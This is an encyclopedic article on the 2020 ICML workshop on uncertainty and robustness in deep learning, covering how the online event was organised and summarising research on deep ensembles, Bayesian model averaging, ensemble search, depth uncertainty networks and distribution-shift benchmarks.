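# The 2020 ICML Workshop on Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning

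## How the workshop was organised and how it ran online

The second Workshop on Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning (UDL) took place online on Friday 17 July 2020, as part of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It had five invited talks, a panel, fourteen short talks on submitted papers and 140 posters. They all addressed the same weakness of neural networks, which produce an output for any input, often with high confidence, even when the input is unlike anything in their training data.

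In ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning Workshop (UDL)*, the organisers give the example of a network that reads handwritten digits but receives a picture of a cat. The network's last layer turns its internal scores into ten probabilities, one per digit, that add up to one. It has no option for "none of these", and ordinary training does not make it spread the probability evenly across the digits when a picture is unfamiliar. The network may therefore label the cat a 7 with near certainty.

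### The basic terms

A network is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 points. The expected calibration error summarises many such gaps in one number. To calculate it, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If the same network makes another 100 predictions at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the second gap is zero and the expected calibration error is 10 points.

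A perfectly calibrated model may be unable to tell one input from another. *Practical Uncertainty Estimation & Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, a December 2020 tutorial by Tran, Snoek and Lakshminarayanan, two of whom helped organise the workshop, gives an example with ten inputs, three of them in the positive class. A model that answers 0.3 every time is perfectly calibrated but useless for separating the two classes. Papers in the field therefore usually report a second kind of score alongside calibration. One is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. The constant model scores 0.21, while a model that gives 0.9 to the three positives and 0.1 to the other seven scores 0.01. Another is the negative log-likelihood, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability the model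 gave to each correct answer, so it grows without limit as a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is later used on. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. For example, a pedestrian filmed by a road camera in fog is still a pedestrian. Under label shift, the class frequencies change but each class looks the same, as when an illness becomes more common in winter with the same symptoms. New classes can also appear, in which case every label the network can give them is wrong. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that do not come from the training distribution, so that nobody has to trust the model on them. The simplest detector passes an input to a human when the highest class probability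 falls below a threshold. It fails on the cat because the network is confident in its wrong answer.

Two kinds of model come up again and again in the workshop's papers. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights, whose predicted probabilities the user averages. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. One starts from a prior distribution, updates it on the training data D to get a posterior, and predicts by averaging over all settings w of the weights:

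p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Bayesian model averaging weights each model in the class by its posterior probability. This average is an integral that nobody can compute exactly for a deep network, so much of the research concerns approximations to it. Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks both address what Tran and colleagues call model uncertainty: many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well but may give different predictions on other inputs. More data reduces this uncertainty, but collecting more similar images does not remove data uncertainty, which arises, for example, when human annotators label the same image differently.

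An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The organisers grouped adversarial examples with changes in time, place, hardware and image quality as kinds of change a model might face after training.

### Organisers and forerunners

Five researchers organised the 2020 workshop. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and Jasper Snoek were at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Dan Hendrycks was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and Thomas Dietterich was a professor at Oregon State University. Yixuan (Sharon) Li, the fifth organiser, opened the day. ICML (2019) lists Li as an incoming assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and ICML (2021) lists Li as an assistant professor there.

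Lakshminarayanan had also co-organised a 2018 workshop on Uncertainty in Deep Learning. Its title did not yet mention robustness, but robustness to distribution shift was one of its nine suggested topics. Most of the others were ways to represent or use uncertainty. The first UDL followed at ICML in Long Beach, California, on 14 June 2019, with four areas of interest, one of them robustness to "adversarial and non-adversarial corruptions". For 2020 the organisers widened that area to out-of-distribution generalisation in general and added another for benchmarks. They also dropped "security" from the list of topics and added model misspecification, which was the subject of one of the six contributed talks. Misspecification means that no model in the chosen class matches the process that produced the data.

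The organisers' writing from around this time shows a link with AI safety, though they did not emphasise it. In the abstract of their lecture *Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, Lakshminarayanan, Tran and Snoek wrote that deep learning models are bad at signalling failure, and that this has "considerable safety implications" in applications such as healthcare and self-driving cars. A diagram in the tutorial by Tran and colleagues shows safety as a neighbour of uncertainty and robustness, close to "graceful failure" and trustworthy machine learning. The workshop's own description did not use the word in 2020. It described models that "reliably predict" in open environments, and the organisers replaced this with "safely deployed" only in the 2021 version. In these texts, safety means that a deployed system should not fail silently.

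### From the call to the programme

Lakshminarayanan (2020), in *Call for Papers*, invited submissions on 29 March 2020, through a machine learning mailing list. The call named five areas:

1. learning algorithms that can detect changes in the data distribution;
2. ways to estimate and calibrate a network's confidence, in typical and unforeseen situations;
3. methods to improve generalisation outside the training distribution;
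4. benchmark datasets and protocols for evaluating models under shift;
5. applications, such as robotics, self-driving vehicles and medical imaging.

Papers could be up to four pages long, excluding references and appendices, and authors did not have to hide their names from reviewers. The original deadline was 22 May. The organisers moved it to 12 June and then to 14 June, which Lakshminarayanan announced on the list on 11 June, referring to "the recent challenging situations". ICML expected to announce its decisions on main conference papers on 1 June, so the later deadline meant that authors knew those decisions before they had to submit to UDL. Authors heard the workshop's decisions on 30 June and had until 8 July to send a final version.

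In the UDL workshop's *Call for Papers* (2020), the organisers accepted papers that were under review elsewhere or recently published, provided that the authors declared the overlap, and said that there would be no official proceedings. The workshop was "non-archival", so a paper there did not count as a publication and could still be published later. These rules suited authors and made the programme a fair sample of what the field was working on that summer. They also make the results less convenient to cite, because many of the papers exist in a longer conference or preprint version too, sometimes with different experiments and figures from the four-page version of July 2020.

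The programme ran for eight and a half hours. It was scheduled in Pacific time, although the conference no longer had a physical location. The table also gives Central European and Japanese times. In Japan, everything after the first invited talk fell on Saturday.

| Pacific | Central Europe | Japan | Item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:30 | 16:30 | 23:30 | Opening remarks, Yixuan Li |
| 7:40 | 16:40 | 23:40 | Matthias Hein, "Towards reliable and robust machine learning" |
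| 8:10 | 17:10 | 0:10 | Eight spotlights |
| 9:00 | 18:00 | 1:00 | Posters, then a break |
| 10:30 | 19:30 | 2:30 | Finale Doshi-Velez, "Uncertainty in Deep Learning: How to be Bayesian?" |
| 11:00 | 20:00 | 3:00 | Percy Liang, "Tradeoffs between Robustness and Accuracy" |
| 11:30 | 20:30 | 3:30 | Panel, then lunch |
| 13:30 | 22:30 | 5:30 | Raquel Urtasun, "Uncertainty and Robustness for Self-driving" |
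| 14:00 | 23:00 | 6:00 | Contributed talks 1–3 |
| 14:30 | 23:30 | 6:30 | Justin Gilmer, "Why Adversarial Examples Feel Like Bugs", then a break |
| 15:30 | 0:30 | 7:30 | Contributed talks 4–6 |

Contributed talks lasted ten minutes and spotlights lasted five. The six contributed talks covered adversarial training, corrupted images, label shift, OOD detection in medical images, the automatic construction of ensembles, and Bayesian model averaging. Ten of the 140 posters had an organiser among their authors, and none of those ten got a talk. Hein, an invited speaker, co-authored one contributed talk and one spotlight.

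The titles in ICML's *Poster Session (click to see links)* give a rough idea of how the rest were divided by topic. Each row below counts the posters whose titles contain a given word, or a compound or inflected form of it, so one poster can count in several rows.

| Word in the title | Posters | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 16 | |
| adversarial | 12 | one uses the word in another sense, for a way of training image segmentation |
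| ensemble | 11 | one is an ensemble of attacks, not of networks |
| shift | 11 | covariate, label, domain, group and distribution shift |
| out-of-distribution (or OOD) together with detection | 9 | |

Fifty-five posters appear in at least one row, and 85 appear in none. The counts are lower limits, because some of the 85 clearly belong to one of the themes. A poster on outlier detection and another on novelty detection address much the same task as the nine in the last row, and one on "blackbox attack" is about adversarial examples, though its title doesn't use that term. The Bayesian row is the longest. Only one title, "Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel", contains both "Bayesian" and "ensemble", at a time when researchers were arguing about how the two approaches relate.

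### The panel and the talk on self-driving

The panel was scheduled for an hour, longer than any other single item except the posters. Its entry in the programme, ICML's *Panel Discussion* (2020), contains only a link to a video call, with no abstract, moderator or names. No public record of who took part or what they discussed has turned up. ICML's *Panel Discussion* for 2019, by contrast, lists Max Welling, Kilian Weinberger, Terrance Boult and Dawn Song, with Dietterich as moderator. Nothing in the 2020 programme indicates whether that year's panellists were the invited speakers.

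Urtasun's talk is only a little better documented. The programme entry, Urtasun (2020), in *Keynote #4 Raquel Urtasun*, has a video but no abstract. Urtasun was then chief scientist of Uber ATG, the ride-hailing company's self-driving unit, and a professor at the University of Toronto, according to the biography with Urtasun (2020), in *Neural Motion Planning for Self-Driving*, a talk for an ICML workshop on autonomous driving. Urtasun (2020), in *Invited Talk 6*, spoke to a workshop on human-in-the-loop learning, and Urtasun (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks for Self-Driving*, gave a fourth ICML talk, whose recording is dated 17 July. Recording let Urtasun give all four talks, which one person could hardly have done in a week of live sessions in different rooms.

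Self-driving was an obvious topic for an invited talk because almost every kind of shift occurs on the road. Tran and colleagues mention night and daylight, suburb and city centre, weather, and construction sites. A car company that collects its data in one city by day faces covariate shift when its cars drive in another city at night. A vehicle also has to act within moments, so passing doubtful cases to a human is harder than it is in a clinic.

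### How it ran online

ICML originally planned to meet in Vienna from 12 to 18 July 2020 and had asked for proposals for workshops at the Messe Wien congress centre on the last two days. After the pandemic began, ICML (2020) told participants in an undated letter from around 23 March that the conference would be entirely virtual, since nobody could predict the state of the world in July. The UDL call went out within about a week of that letter and already described a virtual event.

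Attendance became much cheaper. ICML (2020) charged $100, or $25 for students, including the workshops, and nobody had to pay for a flight or apply for a visa. The chairs counted more than 10,800 attendees from 75 countries for the whole conference (ICML, *Getting Started*, 2020) but gave no figures for single workshops.

Presenters of the fourteen talks uploaded their recordings through a link from SlidesLive, the company that hosted the videos, by 8 July, eight days after learning of their acceptance. The organisers said in the UDL workshop's *Author Instructions* (2020) that there would be no live questions. ICML did not require this. Its main conference combined recorded talks with live question sessions, and at least one other workshop did the same. ML4MD's *Virtual Conference* (2020), the guide to a workshop on machine learning for media discovery, explains how viewers could join a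 Zoom call to ask a speaker a question and have the exchange broadcast to everyone.

UDL attendees were meant to question authors during the poster session, since every paper with a talk also had a poster. This worked for the spotlights, which came just before the poster session. The contributed talks came four to six hours after it ended, so anyone who first heard of a paper in the afternoon had missed the hour when its authors were available and could only use the conference's text chat.

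The poster session was a list of 140 links. Each paper's authors set up their own video call, prepared a few slides, and waited for visitors between 9 and 10 a.m. Pacific time. The organisers asked for calls that could last longer than 40 minutes and were open to the public, with the password built into the link. They suggested Google Meet to authors without a business Zoom account. ML4MD, by contrast, showed its links only to registered attendees, on the day, to prevent "Zoom bombing", in which strangers break into a call to disrupt it.

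At five minutes per poster, with no time lost between calls, a visitor could see 12 of the 140 posters in the one-hour session. The organisers let authors continue into the half-hour coffee break, which raised the number to 18. Seeing all 140 would have taken 11 hours and 40 minutes. Visitors had to choose from a list of links by title, whereas in a hall they could have walked past the posters and stopped at one with a crowd or an unusual graph. Presenters had less chance to see other posters because they were busy in their own calls while the others were running. Seven people were first author of two posters and had two calls to look after at once.

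Uncertainty in Deep Learning's *Schedule* for the 2018 workshop lists 50 minutes of two-minute presentations, one for each poster, which is enough for about 25 posters. Another 75 minutes went to in-person poster sessions, so a visitor could make 15 five-minute stops and see more than half of the posters. A single hour for 140 posters would have been too short even in person in Vienna, so the lack of time in 2020 came as much from the field's growth as from the video calls.

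The hour was also inconvenient for the audience in East Asia. OATML (2020), a machine learning group at Oxford, listed its poster for 4 to 5 p.m. UTC on Friday. The session therefore started at 5 p.m. in Britain and 6 p.m. in most of western Europe, but at midnight in China and 1 a.m. on Saturday in Japan and Korea. Unlike UDL, ML4MD held its poster session twice to give more people a chance to talk to the presenters.

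People valued the conversations that were lost. *ICML 2020 Virtualization Survey Responses* (Daumé and Singh, 2020) includes several comments about talking with authors, from past and prospective participants who had agreed to share their responses. One called asking questions and talking to others about their research "probably the most useful part of attending the conference". Another valued workshops and discussions more than the main programme, because they already knew the papers in their own area from preprints. These are individual remarks from people who chose to write, but they fit this workshop, since anyone could download its accepted papers from its website. ICML did not record the poster calls, and the chairs announced that the chat would be taken down two weeks after the conference.

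The 2021 workshop was again online and ICML's prices were unchanged, but the programme had two live poster sessions of 75 minutes each, one timed for Europe and Asia and one for the Americas. There is a video of that year's panel, whose five members were Dietterich, Chelsea Finn, Kamalika Chaudhuri, Yarin Gal and Uri Shalit.

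## Deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks

By 2020, large comparisons had found deep ensembles better at estimating uncertainty than the Bayesian neural networks that people could train in practice. Some researchers saw ensembles as an alternative that outperformed Bayesian model averaging, while others saw them as one of the better approximations to it.

Wilson (2020) took the second view in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*. Ordinary training picks one setting of the weights, in effect replacing the whole posterior with a single point. A deep ensemble replaces it with several points. Because each network starts from different random weights, the points usually lie in different basins, separate regions where the training loss is low. The Bayesian methods that had performed worse than ensembles concentrated on a single basin. If the networks there make similar predictions, averaging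 more of them adds little. Wilson therefore counted the success of ensembles as evidence for the Bayesian approach, but allowed that single-basin methods might do better with the same amount of computation, since each ensemble member needs its own training run.

Gelada and Buckman, whose earlier criticism Wilson had responded to, objected to the priors. If two networks fit the training data equally well but only one is right about new inputs, the choice between them depends on the prior, and a prior that treats them alike gives no useful uncertainty. Wilson answered that the prior over functions is what matters. Even if the prior over the weights is vague, the structure of a convolutional network makes some functions much more probable than others. This answers the objection that the prior is vague, but it does not show that the more probable functions are the ones that generalise.

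In April, Swaroop and Foong (2020) presented the two camps to a reading group as a "pragmatist" and a "purist" in *Recent Developments in Bayesian Deep Learning*. Wilson presented the Bayesian side again that summer in an ICML tutorial, *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Model Construction*. In *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020) called the relationship between the two approaches "not well understood". They did credit He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, who had a poster at the workshop, with a rigorous link for very wide networks.

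Finale Doshi-Velez's invited talk, "Uncertainty in Deep Learning: How to be Bayesian?", evidently addressed this subject, but only its title is recoverable. The programme entry, *Keynote #2 Finale Doshi-Velez* (2020), links to a video but has no abstract. Doshi-Velez also co-authored four of the posters, all with Weiwei Pan. One was about Bayesian classifiers that express uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs, and another about Bayesian regression on features learned by a network. Pan's *What are Useful Uncertainties for Deep Learning and How Do We Get Them?*, from later that year, discusses the strengths and limitations of deep Bayesian models and of the metrics used to judge them. These works give an idea of the group's interests, but not of how Doshi-Velez answered the question in her title.

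### Masegosa's case against the posterior

Wilson's note acknowledges that Bayesian model averaging assumes one model in the class is correct and averages only because the data have not yet revealed which. If the truth is a combination of models, more data can make the average worse. Andrés Masegosa developed this point into a general argument in the workshop's last contributed talk, "Bayesian model averaging is suboptimal for generalization under model misspecification". The full version is in Masegosa (2019), *Learning under Model Misspecification*, a preprint later revised under the talk's title.

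Let ρ be a distribution that gives each model θ a weight, and let L(θ) be the expected log loss of model θ on new data. One way to score ρ is to average these losses. Another is to average the models' predicted probabilities first and then take the log loss of that one prediction, CE(ρ). Anyone who predicts with the average cares about the second score. The negative logarithm is convex, so the second score is never higher than the first (Jensen's inequality):

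CE(ρ) ≤ E_ρ[L(θ)]

A coin example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the coin is fair and the class contains only two models, one that gives heads a probability of 0.2 and one that gives it 0.8. Each has an expected log loss of −½ ln 0.2 − ½ ln 0.8 = 0.916. An equal mixture of the two predicts 0.5 and has an expected loss of ln 2 = 0.693, the lowest possible for a fair coin.

If the two models start with equal prior weights and the coin is flipped 100 times, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 model by four, and each tail divides them by four. Fifty-five heads is only one standard deviation above the expected number, but it makes the odds 4^10, or about a million to one. The Bayesian average then predicts heads with a probability of almost exactly 0.8, and its loss is again 0.916. More flips don't help, because the difference between the numbers of heads and tails tends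 to grow, so the posterior usually concentrates on one of the two bad models.

The reason is that the posterior minimises a quantity that contains only the first score. As Germain and colleagues had shown in 2016, it is the distribution ρ with the smallest value of

E_ρ[average training loss of θ] + KL(ρ, prior) / n

where n is the number of observations and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far ρ has moved from the prior. Apart from terms that do not depend on ρ, this is a PAC-Bayes bound: an upper limit, valid with high probability over the draw of the training data, on the average loss of the models. As n grows the KL term fades and the posterior concentrates on the best single model. That is optimal only if no mixture predicts better than the best single model. Adding a third model to the coin example, one that gives heads 0.5, would meet this condition, and the same 55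 heads would favour it over the 0.8 model by almost five million to one.

Masegosa proposed minimising a tighter bound. Jensen's inequality ignores how strongly the logarithm curves. Keeping the second-order term of its Taylor expansion gives

CE(ρ) ≤ E_ρ[L(θ)] − V(ρ)

V(ρ) = E_x[ E_ρ[(p(x|θ) − p(x))²] / (2 max_θ p(x|θ)²) ]

where p(x) is the averaged prediction. V is a variance: it is zero when all the models agree and grows as their predictions spread out. In the coin example the average loss is 0.916 whatever the weights, so the first-order bound gives no reason to mix. With equal weights, V is 0.09 / (2 × 0.64) = 0.070, and the second-order bound falls to 0.846. Since V is largest at equal weights, minimising the new bound selects the best mixture. The bound still lies well above the true loss of 0.693. A still tighter variance term, which Masegosa also tested, brings it down to 0.786.

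In practice, the training objective is the one above minus an estimate of V. Masegosa tested it on two small-image datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with networks of 20 hidden units that either classified an image or predicted its lower half from its upper half. The members of each ensemble started from identical weights and saw the same batches of data, so only the variance term could make them differ. The ensembles beat a single network on test log-likelihood, and the tighter term did better than the looser one. The variational versions, which learn a simple distribution over the weights, also improved on standard variational training, except in CIFAR-10 classification, where none of them beat a single network. Masegosa attributed this to a poor prior or too simple a family of distributions.

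The main objection is that large networks may not be misspecified enough for this to matter. Wilson, who was not replying to Masegosa, wrote that concentration on one solution is often desirable because modern networks can represent so many functions. A network with 20 hidden units is a poor test of that claim. Masegosa proved that the ideal minimiser of the second-order bound predicts at least as well as the best single model, but left open when it does strictly better, so an improvement is not guaranteed. The theory also assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, so it does not cover dataset shift.

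*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, explains that Bayesian averaging can fail under shift for almost the opposite reason, because the posterior concentrates too little. If a pixel is black in every training image, the data contain no information about the weights attached to it, and their posterior remains as wide as the prior. If noise then brightens the pixel at test time, the average includes many networks with arbitrary weights there. Training a single network with an ordinary penalty on large weights avoids this, because the penalty pushes the unused weights to zero. Izmailov and colleagues, including Wilson, proposed a different prior as a remedy, which again raises Gelada and Buckman's question of where good priors come from.

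In his lecture *Bayesian deep learning, at DTU PhD school*, Hauberg promised doctoral students he would go from the basics "through why it fails, towards something sensible". He hoped to make them more sceptical rather than sell them a solution.

### Searching for members that differ

Masegosa trained the members of an ensemble jointly, with a reward for disagreement. Zaidi and colleagues avoided joint training because it had performed worse than separate training in earlier experiments, especially for large networks. They sought diversity by varying the architecture (the arrangement of layers, connections and operations), which is the same for every member of an ordinary deep ensemble. Their contributed talk, "Neural Ensemble Search for Performant and Calibrated Predictions", described how to choose several architectures that work well together. The figures below come from the longer, retitled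 version.

The method first builds a pool of several hundred separately trained networks. It then starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds whichever network most reduces the ensemble's loss on validation data, until the ensemble reaches the required size. A network that is mediocre alone can therefore be added if it corrects the others' errors.

NES-RS fills the pool with networks whose architectures are drawn at random, while NES-RE fills it by evolving a population. At each step, NES-RE uses the same greedy selection to find a group of networks that work well together, picks one of them at random as a parent, trains a copy with a small change to its architecture, and discards the oldest network in the population. Every network trained along the way stays in the pool, even after it leaves the population.

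To measure diversity, Zaidi and colleagues used an imaginary "oracle" that already knows the answer and picks the best member for each input. For log loss,

oracle loss ≤ ensemble loss ≤ average loss of the members

In the coin example, the three numbers are 0.223, 0.693 and 0.916. A low oracle loss means that at least one member is usually right, though the ensemble provides no way to tell which one.

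The table gives classification error in per cent for ensembles of ten networks. The deep-ensemble column takes the best of three architectures in each row, which favours the baseline. Severity 5 is the strongest level of artificial image corruption.

| Dataset | Corruption severity | Best deep ensemble | NES-RS | NES-RE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 9.7 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 41.1 | 38.0 | 37.4 |
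| CIFAR-100 | none | 30.9 | 30.7 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 64.3 | 62.4 | 61.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | none | 37.5 | 37.4 | 37.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 70.2 |

The gains on clean images are half a point or less. They are larger on corrupted CIFAR images, but the baseline's margin of error on CIFAR-100 is 3.2 points, which is wide enough to cover the difference. Calibration improved more clearly, with expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 falling by up to 40% relative to the baselines.

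In a second experiment, Zaidi and colleagues used a catalogue of 15,625 architectures that other researchers had trained, which let them build a deep ensemble from the architecture with the best validation loss. With three members each, NES-RE had a lower error than that ensemble on clean CIFAR-100 (23.5% against 26.4%) but a higher error on clean CIFAR-10 (7.6% against 7.2%), so varying the architectures is not always better than repeating an excellent one.

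To test whether the selection step alone could explain the improvement, Zaidi and colleagues chose one good architecture for Tiny ImageNet, trained many copies of it and applied the same greedy selection to them. The strongest version of this baseline required 400 trained networks, including those used to find the architecture. NES-RE did better with 200, which suggests that the variety of architectures itself matters. Results on CIFAR-10 suggest the same. The average member of NES-RE had a worse log loss than the average member of the deep ensemble whose architecture came from random search (0.493 against 0.438), but NES-RE had a lower oracle loss (0.088 against 0.125) and performed better as an ensemble.

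Training 200 to 400 networks to keep ten takes a lot of computation. Zaidi and colleagues pointed out that most of their baselines need even more, counting the search for a good single architecture, but someone who uses an architecture from the literature needs only ten training runs. *Neural Ensemble Search via Bayesian Sampling* (2021) describes a variant that, in ensembles of three, found stronger individual members than NES-RS with comparable diversity.

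The more serious objection is that Zaidi and colleagues prepared for shift by selecting the final ensemble on corrupted validation images. The types of corruption differed from those in the test, and the strongest baseline at severity 5 also used corrupted validation images to choose its architecture, but the user still needs some idea of what kind of shift to expect. *Bayesian Quadrature for Neural Ensemble Search* (2023) calls this assumption "unrealistic in practice" and reports a test in which only the test images were corrupted. There, a newer method matched NES-RE on accuracy and was significantly better on calibration and log-likelihood. The comparison does not show whether NES-RE keeps its lead over ordinary deep ensembles in this harder setting.

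### Averaging over depth

An ensemble of ten networks, even a well-chosen one, has to run all ten for every prediction. In *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, the full version of their spotlight, Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato (2020) tried to get several predictions from one network. They kept a single setting of the weights and placed a probability distribution over the network's depth.

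A deep network processes an input through a sequence of blocks, each of which refines the result of the one before. Normally only the last result goes to the output layers. In a depth uncertainty network (DUN), the output layers also turn the intermediate results into predictions, as though the network had stopped at that block. With q(d = i) as the probability of depth i, the final prediction for an input x is

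p(y | x) = Σ_i p(y | x, d = i) q(d = i), for i from 0 to D

Averaging the predictions from each depth, weighted by that depth's probability, is Bayesian model averaging with a finite sum in place of the intractable integral over weights. It needs only one forward pass because the network computes every shallower result on its way to the deepest block. The averaged prediction becomes less certain when the predictions from different depths differ. Blocks too early to predict well get a low probability and only extract features.

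Training such a network directly put all the posterior probability on one arbitrary depth. Each depth's share of the training signal was proportional to its current posterior probability, so a depth that got ahead received more training and pulled further ahead. Antorán and colleagues avoided this by learning q, the distribution over depths, as a separate set of parameters alongside the weights. Because q changed more slowly than the weights, several depths had time to become useful. At the optimum, q equals the exact posterior over depth. They argued that modern networks are flexible enough for several depths to explain the data at once, even with a large dataset, where the posterior might be expected to concentrate on a single depth.

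They compared DUNs with ensembles of five networks and with Monte Carlo dropout, which here averaged ten predictions from one network, with random units switched off each time. All the image classifiers used ResNet-50, which has 16 main blocks, and the DUN averaged over the first 13. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ensembles were clearly best at every severity, and the DUN was the most robust of the methods that train a single network. At the highest severity, its log-likelihood matched that of an ensemble of about 1.8 networks.

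The DUN's forward pass took about 2% longer than an ordinary network's. The DUN made predictions ten times faster than the five-network ensemble, counting the time to load each ensemble member into memory. Without loading time, it would be roughly five times faster, based on the timings Antorán and colleagues report.

On tabular data the speed advantage was less consistent. In a task with two million flight records, all three methods reached the same log-likelihood, but the DUN was slower than dropout because tuning had produced a deeper network for it. The DUN also had a slightly larger prediction error than the other two methods.

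When tested on separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, the DUN was too uncertain about some images of the kind it was trained on. Recomputing the exact posterior over depth fixed this and brought the DUN's performance close to that of the ensembles, but required another pass through the training data.

Antorán and colleagues also trained separate networks of different depths and averaged their predictions. These ensembles beat ordinary ones on corrupted images, even when all five members were relatively shallow, which supports Zaidi and colleagues' case for varied architectures. The result also points to the main limit of DUNs, which is that the same weights have to fit the data well and produce different predictions at each depth. Antorán and colleagues left for future work tests on transformers and the search for a training method that does both better.

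## Dataset shift: benchmarks and adaptation

Zaidi et al. and Antorán et al. both tested robustness on artificially corrupted images. Two posters presented conflicting views on how much such tests reveal about the shifts that occur in practice. Other papers presented methods that leave training unchanged and use unlabelled test data to correct for the shift afterwards.

The best-known artificial test is ImageNet-C. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1.2 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, simulated fog and JPEG compression, to the validation images at five levels of severity. According to Hendrycks's slides *Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Computer Vision and NLP*, a ResNet-50 classifier gets 76% of the clean images right but only 39% of the corrupted ones.

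### Do gains on artificial corruptions carry over?

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Eighty-six of the models used an intervention meant to make them robust, and 30 were trained on far more data than the standard training set. The conditions included corruptions, adversarial attacks and seven natural shifts, which are test sets of unmodified images. Two of these are ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

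A model may do better on shifted images simply because it is better at the task. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues took 78 models with ordinary training and fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on the standard one. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that prediction:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

If the curve predicts 60% accuracy for a model and the model gets 63%, its effective robustness is 3 points. An intervention can raise effective robustness while making the model less accurate on both tests, so the paper also compares each robust model with the one it came from. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than a ResNet-50 without adversarial training.

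On ImageNetV2 the curve fit almost perfectly, and few models rose above it. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only weakly correlated with effective robustness to corruptions (r = 0.24) and uncorrelated with robustness to adversarial attacks (r = −0.05). Training on more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it didn't always help. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.23.

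Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached the opposite conclusion about artificial tests. The revised version of their paper, which supplies the figures below, introduces four test sets:

- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
- StreetView StoreFronts has pictures of shopfronts in which the country, the year or the camera differs from the training data, one at a time.
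- DeepFashion Remixed has pictures of clothing that vary in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the item is hidden.
- Real Blurry Images has 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr.

They used these sets to test four hypotheses: that robustness improves with larger models, self-attention (layers that relate distant parts of an image), pretraining on more data, and diverse data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). Their own augmentation method, DeepAugment, randomly damages a network built to compress or sharpen images, for example by reversing the signs of some weights, then passes each image through it. The resulting images are distorted but recognisable. AugMix, an earlier method, combines simple operations such as shifting the image or reducing its colours.

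The table gives error in per cent on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes and on ImageNet-R.

| Model | Photographs | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| with self-attention | 7.0 | 63.2 |
| with pretraining on ten times as much labelled data | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| ResNet-152 (larger) | 6.8 | 58.7 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |

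The last row is hard to reconcile with the claim that interventions do not help with natural shifts. Error on ordinary photographs hardly changed, so better general accuracy cannot explain the 10.7-point improvement on renditions. The same combination did best on ImageNet-C and Real Blurry Images, and every intervention that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the blurry photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues called this a "resounding validation" of artificial benchmarks.

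Results on their other two sets were less encouraging. A ResNet-50 trained on North American shopfronts had an error of 27.2% on new pictures from the same region and 56.7% on French ones. AugMix reduced the French error only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On DeepFashion Remixed, no method improved much more than its better performance on ordinary test images would explain.

Taori and colleagues responded by analysing ImageNet-R themselves, and found that DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there. The two groups agree on that result but differ over how far to generalise from it. Taori and colleagues averaged over many corruptions and compared the average mainly with results on ImageNetV2, whose photographs closely resemble the originals, so training on distorted textures helps little. ImageNetV2 may also exaggerate the drop in accuracy. Hendrycks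 and colleagues cite an estimate that correcting for statistical bias in its construction shrinks the drop from between 11 and 14 points to 3.6. Their own evidence is also narrow, since Real Blurry Images covers only one type of corruption and both of their successes involve texture or sharpness.

The results suggest that gains on artificial corruptions carry over when a natural shift changes texture and fine detail, but mostly do not when it changes the location or content of the scene. The ensemble results on corrupted CIFAR images are therefore better evidence of how ensembles would perform on images from a dirty lens than on images from a camera in another country.

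### Recomputing the batch statistics

*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020), a contributed talk, proposed a way to make image classifiers more robust to corrupted images without new training. The method changed only the batch normalisation layers, which almost all leading classifiers then contained. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), including workshop organisers Lakshminarayanan and Snoek, had the same idea independently and presented it as a poster, *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*.

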